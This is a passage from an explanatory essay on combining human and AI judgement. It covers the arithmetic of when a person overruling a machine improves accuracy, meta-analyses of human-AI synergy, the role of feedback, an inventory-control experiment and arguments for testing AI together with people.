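Adding points is a poor way to handle requirements that should be decisive, such as an ethical reason for a person to decide. Such a reason adds only 4 points, which would raise the score for photographing specimens from 16 to 20, halfway between the task marked for automation and the next lowest. Irons and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the criteria may be more useful as a list of things to investigate.

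More basically, the questionnaire does not cover how often the machine or the person is wrong. It treats a need to maintain accuracy as a reason to keep a person involved, even if the machine makes half as many errors, as it does on routine cases in the office example. The questionnaire can help an organisation notice harms that accuracy scores omit, such as loss of skill, but it cannot replace a comparison of human and machine performance.

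### Skill, responsibility and a diet of hard cases

Bainbridge's warning that skill fades without practice applies to divided work too. Suppose people's error rate on routine cases rises from 4% to 8% after the machine takes those cases over. Nobody would notice while the machine was running, but if it broke down for 1,000 cases, people would make 80 errors instead of 40. In their literature review, Irons and colleagues advise against full automation when workers need to keep the skill to do the task by hand.

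MASAI provides little evidence on this point. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI or without it, so they kept practising unaided reading throughout the trial. A clinic that used AI for every mammogram would not give its radiologists that practice.

One remedy is to have people work through some routine cases without seeing the machine's answers. In the office example, 80 such cases for every 1,000 would keep staff in practice, help train newcomers and provide the random sample needed to check the machine. The machine's decisions could still stand unless the comparison revealed an error, so the main drawback would be the staff time required.

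Responsibility is harder to divide than cases. A physician can hardly be held responsible for a prescription that no physician saw. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) therefore prohibits Nolla Health from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that its AI causes. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health-law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether the company behind an AI will bear the responsibility that a prescribing doctor normally has, because courts have not yet had to decide. An organisation can at least record who or what decided each case, and name the person who set the rule for dividing the cases.

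People who receive only hard cases may also tire sooner. If this raised their error rate on those cases from 8% to 12%, the perfect split would produce 40 errors instead of 32, which is still fewer than the machine's 46. At 15%, people would do no better than the machine even on the hard cases, so dividing the cases would no longer reduce errors.

Automation may also save less time than it appears to. If a routine case takes three minutes and a hard one twelve, automating the routine 80% of cases saves only half the working time. A manager who therefore kept only one-fifth of the staff would leave them badly overworked. The manager might also think the staff's work had deteriorated, because their average error rate would rise from 4.8% to 8% even if they handled every hard case as well as before.

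## When a person decides with the machine's advice

An organisation can show a person the machine's answer to every case and let the person decide, instead of dividing the cases between them. A radiologist might look at a scan, read the software's diagnosis and then write the final one. The person can catch the machine's mistakes, but can also reject answers that were right. The pair does better than the machine alone only if the mistakes the person catches outnumber the right answers the person rejects.

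### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as "fracture" and "no fracture". Out of 100 cases, the machine is right on 90, the person on 80, and both on 75. That means only the machine is right on 15 cases, only the person is right on 5, and both are wrong on 5.

If the person keeps every answer that the machine shares, the 20 disagreements determine whether the pair does better than its members. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the person settles on the right answer:

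pair's accuracy = 75% + q × 20%

The pair beats the machine's 90% only if q is above 75%. If the person settled disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair would score 85%, better than the person alone but worse than the machine. Even perfect choices would bring the pair to only 95%, because in five cases neither the person nor the machine proposes the right answer.

More generally, let B be the share of cases that both get right, m the share that only the machine gets right and h the share that only the person gets right. The pair scores B + q(m + h) and the machine scores B + m, so the pair beats the machine only if

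q > m ÷ (m + h)

The right-hand side is the score that somebody would get on the disagreements by always following the machine.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that if the machine is more accurate than the person, and the person keeps the answers they share, the pair achieves synergy exactly when correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. In the example, a person who overrules the machine 6 times and is right 4 times raises the score from 90 to 92. One who overrules it 10 times and is right 4 times lowers it to 88. The person needs to be right in more than 50% of overrides, but overruling at random would be right only 25% of the time, because only a quarter of the disagreements favour the person.

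The ceiling depends on how many errors the person and the machine share. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 2 cases, and the ceiling would be 98%. If the person were also wrong on all ten cases the machine got wrong, the ceiling would be 90%, and even perfect judgement could not produce synergy. A machine that is right 87% of the time can therefore be a better adviser than one that is right 90% of the time, if it shares fewer errors with the person.

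*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) extends this idea to rules that combine two answers using each side's confidence. As shared errors become more common, more of the remaining disagreements are cases in which both sides are nearly guessing, so confidence helps little in choosing between their answers. The paper's formula for how much overlap in errors is too much is exact only when both sides are barely better than chance, and it doesn't cover discussions that produce an answer neither side had at first.

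### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People can miss synergy through over-reliance, which means accepting the machine's wrong answers, or under-reliance, which means rejecting its right ones. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes the ideal, called appropriate reliance, as following the AI when it is right and the person was wrong at first, and ignoring it when it is wrong and the person was right.

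To measure this, researchers have to record the person's answer before showing the machine's. Campagner and colleagues collected seven clinical studies that did so. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show how often clinicians changed their minds when only the clinician or only the machine was right.

| Task | Clinicians' first answer | AI | Clinicians' final answer | Switched when only the AI was right | Switched when only the clinician was right |
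|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

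With the AI's advice, clinicians improved on their first answers in all seven studies, but they outperformed the AI in only three. The AI did better in the other four.

The counts for these four suggest under-reliance on the AI, although Campagner and colleagues describe them as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In the knee study, the AI was right and the radiologist's first answer was wrong in 284 readings, and the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of them. Radiologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. Asking clinicians to commit to an answer first may have contributed, because people may be reluctant to abandon a diagnosis they have just written down.

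In the colitis study, 70 more of the 4,336 readings were right on the final answer than on the first. But 37 of those 70 came from readings in which the AI had agreed with the clinician's first answer, so disagreement from the AI cannot have prompted those changes. The clinicians may have benefited just from looking again. The study needs a control group that looks twice without AI to show how much of the gain came from the second look.

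### Hedges' g

To combine studies that measure different things, such as diagnoses, price forecasts and essays, researchers need a common unit. They often use Hedges' g:

g = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ s × [1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9)]

Here s is the standard deviation within the groups and N is the total number of participants. The part in square brackets corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. Suppose 20 people with AI average 75 points, 20 people without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference is 0.5 standard deviations, and the correction reduces it to a g of 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI then scores higher than about 69% of people without it.

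A five-point gain would give a g of about 1 if the standard deviation were 5, and about 0.25 if it were 20. A hospital therefore needs the original scores, not just g, to work out how many errors a system would prevent.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues did a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They started with 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, covered 106 experiments and provided 370 comparisons.

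| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where people were stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where AI was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
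| Synergy when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but on average an organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better to use either the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. AI improved people's performance most in experiments where it was the stronger of the two (g = 0.74), but in those experiments the pair also fell furthest behind the AI alone.

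Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with three tasks from one paper and give figures for two of them. The tasks used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%.

The disagreement condition helps explain the difference. Assuming people and the AI erred independently, people with advice chose the right answer in about 60% of the reviews where either the person or the AI, but not both, was right. They needed 69% to beat the AI. In the bird task, they chose correctly in about 86% of such cases and needed 61% to beat their own unaided score.

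Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) provides some support from an experiment with an AI assistant that was right 75% of the time. Users who were more accurate on their own were more likely to accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. The condition is also harder to meet when people are worse at the task because they are right in a smaller share of their disagreements with the machine, so they have to pick out rarer exceptions with less skill.

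Creating content may offer more room for synergy because a writer isn't limited to choosing between two answers. The writer can supply an idea, let the AI draft the routine parts and replace a bad paragraph while keeping the rest. The evidence is thin, since only 34 comparisons involved creating content and the confidence interval for their average effect includes zero, although the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

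Results varied greatly between experiments, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. People had the final say in more than 95% of the systems, so the average mostly reflects advice to a person and is weak evidence about deferral. Smaller experiments tended to report larger augmentation, which suggests that journals may be less likely to publish studies in which AI failed to help people, so the 0.64 could be too high. The researchers found no such pattern for synergy.

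### The 2026 update on generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were classifiers and other traditional AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents search for papers, decide which qualify, extract the numbers and update the analysis as new papers appear. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

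Augmentation was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61), and synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). More capable AI has therefore not made synergy the normal result in published experiments. There is also no good evidence that synergy has become rarer, because its interval overlaps widely with the one from 2024. Removing 8 outlying experiments shrank the synergy estimate to −0.20.

The synergy estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because the rest had no AI-only arm. These come from 54 of the 451 experiments in the analysis. Researchers may be more likely to test AI alone when they expect it to do well, which would make the estimate too pessimistic for other tasks.

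The two analyses disagree about some of the conditions that affect results:

| Condition | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI stronger than people alone | More augmentation, less synergy | More augmentation |
| People and AI do different parts of the task | No significant effect | More augmentation and more synergy |
| AI explains its answers | No significant effect | More augmentation |
| Participants are online crowdworkers | No significant effect | Less augmentation |

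The most encouraging result of the 2024 analysis was that pairs beat people working alone by 0.46 even when people were stronger than the AI. That result has not clearly reappeared in the newer experiments with generative AI, where pairs beat people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were.

The most useful new finding for someone designing a system is that dividing the labour is associated with better results, but it is tentative. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which the designers assigned parts of the task to each side in advance. They averaged +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the update, the p-value for the effect on synergy is 0.031, but the researchers did not correct for the number of conditions they tested. If they had tested ten unrelated conditions that made no difference, the chance of at least one p-value that low would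 be about 27%. Experimenters may also divide the labour mainly on tasks that split easily, so the task could explain the better results. Only an experiment that gives every team the same task and randomly chooses which teams divide it can settle this.

Using AI agents for the analysis adds a further risk. A separate AI model checked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of those made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to 10% of papers. The researchers did the human checks themselves, and those were also small. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, and because peer review takes time, many of them must have tested models that better ones have since replaced.

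### Learning when to trust the machine

People can hardly learn when to overrule a machine if nobody tells them the correct answers. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30.

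Thirty cases are too few for a person to learn what kind of case the machine gets wrong, even with feedback. With the accuracies in the first example, the person would disagree with the machine in about six of them, and should overrule it in only one or two of those six.

Berger and colleagues estimated synergy with and without feedback. Their intervals are credible intervals, each with a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

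| Condition | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Across all the studies, the estimated benefit of feedback was 0.34, but the interval was −0.01 to 0.69. Among the studies with explanations, the estimate was 0.60, with an interval of 0 to 0.94. Among those without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference. They suggest that an explanation helps only when people can find out whether to believe it. Without feedback, a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer may do harm.

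This is a plausible explanation for the missing synergy, but the re-analysis cannot establish it. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. The estimate for explanations with feedback uses only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes a small loss. However, most of the studies reported only average performance over the whole session. If people improved during it, those averages understate what they had learned by the end. In three studies with results for each case, participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, provided they received useful signals about its accuracy.

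Even if feedback works, many workplaces cannot provide it quickly. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning may not hear about the missed cancer for two years. An employer could instead train staff on old cases with known outcomes, and include enough of the machine's errors for them to recognise a pattern. The training cases would contain more errors than the real work, so the employer would have to tell staff how often the machine is wrong in practice, or they might learn to overrule it too often.

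Another option is to have a formula, rather than the person, make the final choice. The formula can weight the person's and the machine's answers by past accuracy and stated confidence. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when a statistical method combines independent judgements from people and AI. This approach saves no labour, because the person has to judge every case without seeing the machine's answer.

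### An experiment in which the pair did better

Managing stock gives regular feedback, because a shop soon sees how much it has sold. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants in a classroom experiment play games based on real clothing sales. Each period, the player decided how many units of a product to order. Unsold units cost money to store, and customers who found the shelf empty did not come back to buy later. Some orders arrived late, and in one game some never arrived.

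A standard optimisation tool used past demand, the expected delivery time and the costs of having too much or too little stock to recommend an order. A language model also received the product description and the date, and gave a written explanation with its recommendation. Each participant played up to three games, one under each of the three arrangements that involved a person. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever storing leftover stock.

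| Who made the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0.376 |
| Language model using the tool | 0.482 |
| Person using the tool | 0.466 |
| Person using the tool and the model's advice | 0.534 |
| Language model using the tool, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

To test for synergy, the researchers took the higher average score in each game, for either people or the model using the tool, and averaged these scores across the games to get 0.484. People who had both the tool and the model's advice scored 0.534, about 10% more, a gap that would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

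The "human-only" arm in this comparison is a person with an optimisation tool. That is a sensible baseline for a retailer that already uses such software, but the experiment does not measure how well people would do unaided. Its clearest result is that a person improved the orders of a model that already had the tool, from 0.482 to 0.534.

The players' changes to the model's recommendations suggest how. The tool counted missing orders as still on their way, so it ordered too little. The model sometimes missed this error, and players ordered more than the model recommended. In the game about a blazer, they ordered less than the model in summer and more as autumn approached. They also reacted strongly to sudden jumps in demand. An order is a number, so players who partly agreed with the model could adjust its recommendation slightly instead of accepting or rejecting it. The ceiling for choosing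 between two answers therefore does not apply.

People advised by a model can average higher than both the model and the same people working alone, even if no individual beats the better of their own solo score and the model's. Suppose a weak player scores 0.30 alone, a strong player scores 0.60 alone, and the model scores 0.50. If the weak player copies the model and the strong player ignores it, they average 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the model and 0.45 for the players alone, although each player has only matched the better score already available to them.

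Baek and colleagues therefore estimated the average gain over whichever was better for each player. It was 0.048 in the first game (interval 0.004 to 0.091), −0.012 in the second (−0.037 to 0.009) and 0.022 in the third (−0.034 to 0.074), so only the first game provides clear evidence of such a gain. They also estimated that at least 30% to 60% of players benefited, depending on the game. The lower end of that range is weak evidence because the method uses the largest gap between two distributions of scores, and with only about 20 players in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points.

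Players who approved each order did much better than those who gave the model occasional guidance. A company that moves its staff from making decisions to supervising a model that makes them could therefore lose some of the benefit. Baek and colleagues caution that better models or better ways of giving guidance could change this result. A stronger model might also leave less for people to correct, as happened in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o.

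### The case for testing people with AI

Few AI benchmarks test how well a person and an AI system solve a task together. In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that researchers should use more of these tests, which they call "centaur evaluations". They expect them to be more realistic, to measure qualities such as helpfulness directly and to steer developers towards AI that assists people instead of replacing them.

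Their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, describes the result of such a test as a function:

Y = f(K, L)

where Y is performance, K is the amount of computing and L is the number of minutes a person spends. The human-only score is f(0, L), the AI-only score is f(K, 0) and the combined score is f(K, L). By varying L, researchers can find out what another minute of a person's time adds. If a five-minute check raises the score from 80 to 88 and a further hour raises it only to 89, a company can plan for the five minutes. Most of the experiments in the meta-analyses provide just one point on this curve.

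Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that benchmarks that pit AI against people encourage companies to build substitutes for workers, which could increase inequality and leave people with less influence. Such benchmarks also tend to reward confident answers and rarely give credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping a user learn, all of which could make an AI system a better partner. The paper gives no estimate of how strongly benchmarks affect what companies build.

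The main objection to testing models with people is that it takes more time and money. Researchers can run a model on a fixed set of questions overnight, but a test with people requires recruitment, payment and often ethical approval, and its results vary with the participants' skill. Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing. Every model would take standalone tests, promising ones would work with simulated users, and those close to release would work with real people. They accept that simulated users probably show less fatigue and bias than real ones, so they would use simulations only for early screening.

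They also outline a first benchmark, in which participants fix real problems in open-source software. It would compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI taking turns. Researchers would record how many problems each group solved, how long it took and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI. They would also test participants without AI before and after the session, to see whether working with it had improved or weakened their skills.

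### Why the machine-only arm still matters

Kulveit and colleagues include AI alone in their benchmark, and Haupt and Brynjolfsson's framework treats it as a baseline. But most experiments on generative AI leave it out, which can reverse the practical conclusion. In the study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% without AI and 69% with it, while the AI alone scored 73%. Without that last figure, a website might have hired people to check reviews with AI, although the AI would have done better alone.

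The choice of tasks can hide the same problem. *CentaurEval* (2025), a benchmark for programming with AI, uses tasks that coding agents rarely solve alone and that people would find inefficient to do by hand. These tasks are good for comparing ways of working together, but they cannot show how often a company's own tasks need both a person and AI, because the designers left out tasks that AI can already do alone.

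The machine-only arm is useful even where the law requires a person to decide. Legislators can use the difference in accuracy between the AI alone and a person using its advice to see how much the requirement reduces accuracy. Managers can use it to see how much they could gain by improving the way staff use the advice.

Synergy alone is still a crude basis for a decision. Ferrario and colleagues point out that this yes-or-no measure ignores the size of the gain and the effort required. A pair that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% achieves synergy even if the person's time costs more than the prevented errors would have. A person and a machine that both perform very poorly can also achieve synergy by doing slightly better together, and an overall gain can hide worse results for some groups of people.

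Conversely, a pair without synergy may be worth having if the person prevents the worst errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024. Suppose a machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, 19 costing $100 each and one costing $100,000. If the pair makes 30 errors costing $100 each on the same cases, it is less accurate, but its errors cost $3,000 instead of $101,900. Researchers can detect this benefit only if they record the cost of each error and test enough cases for rare errors to appear.

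Researchers can rerun the machine-only arm with each new model, but they must test people again for the combined arm, because people may respond differently to the new model's advice. If the new model alone scores higher than the old pair did, the old result no longer justifies keeping a person involved for accuracy, and the organisation needs a new experiment to find out whether people can improve on the new model.
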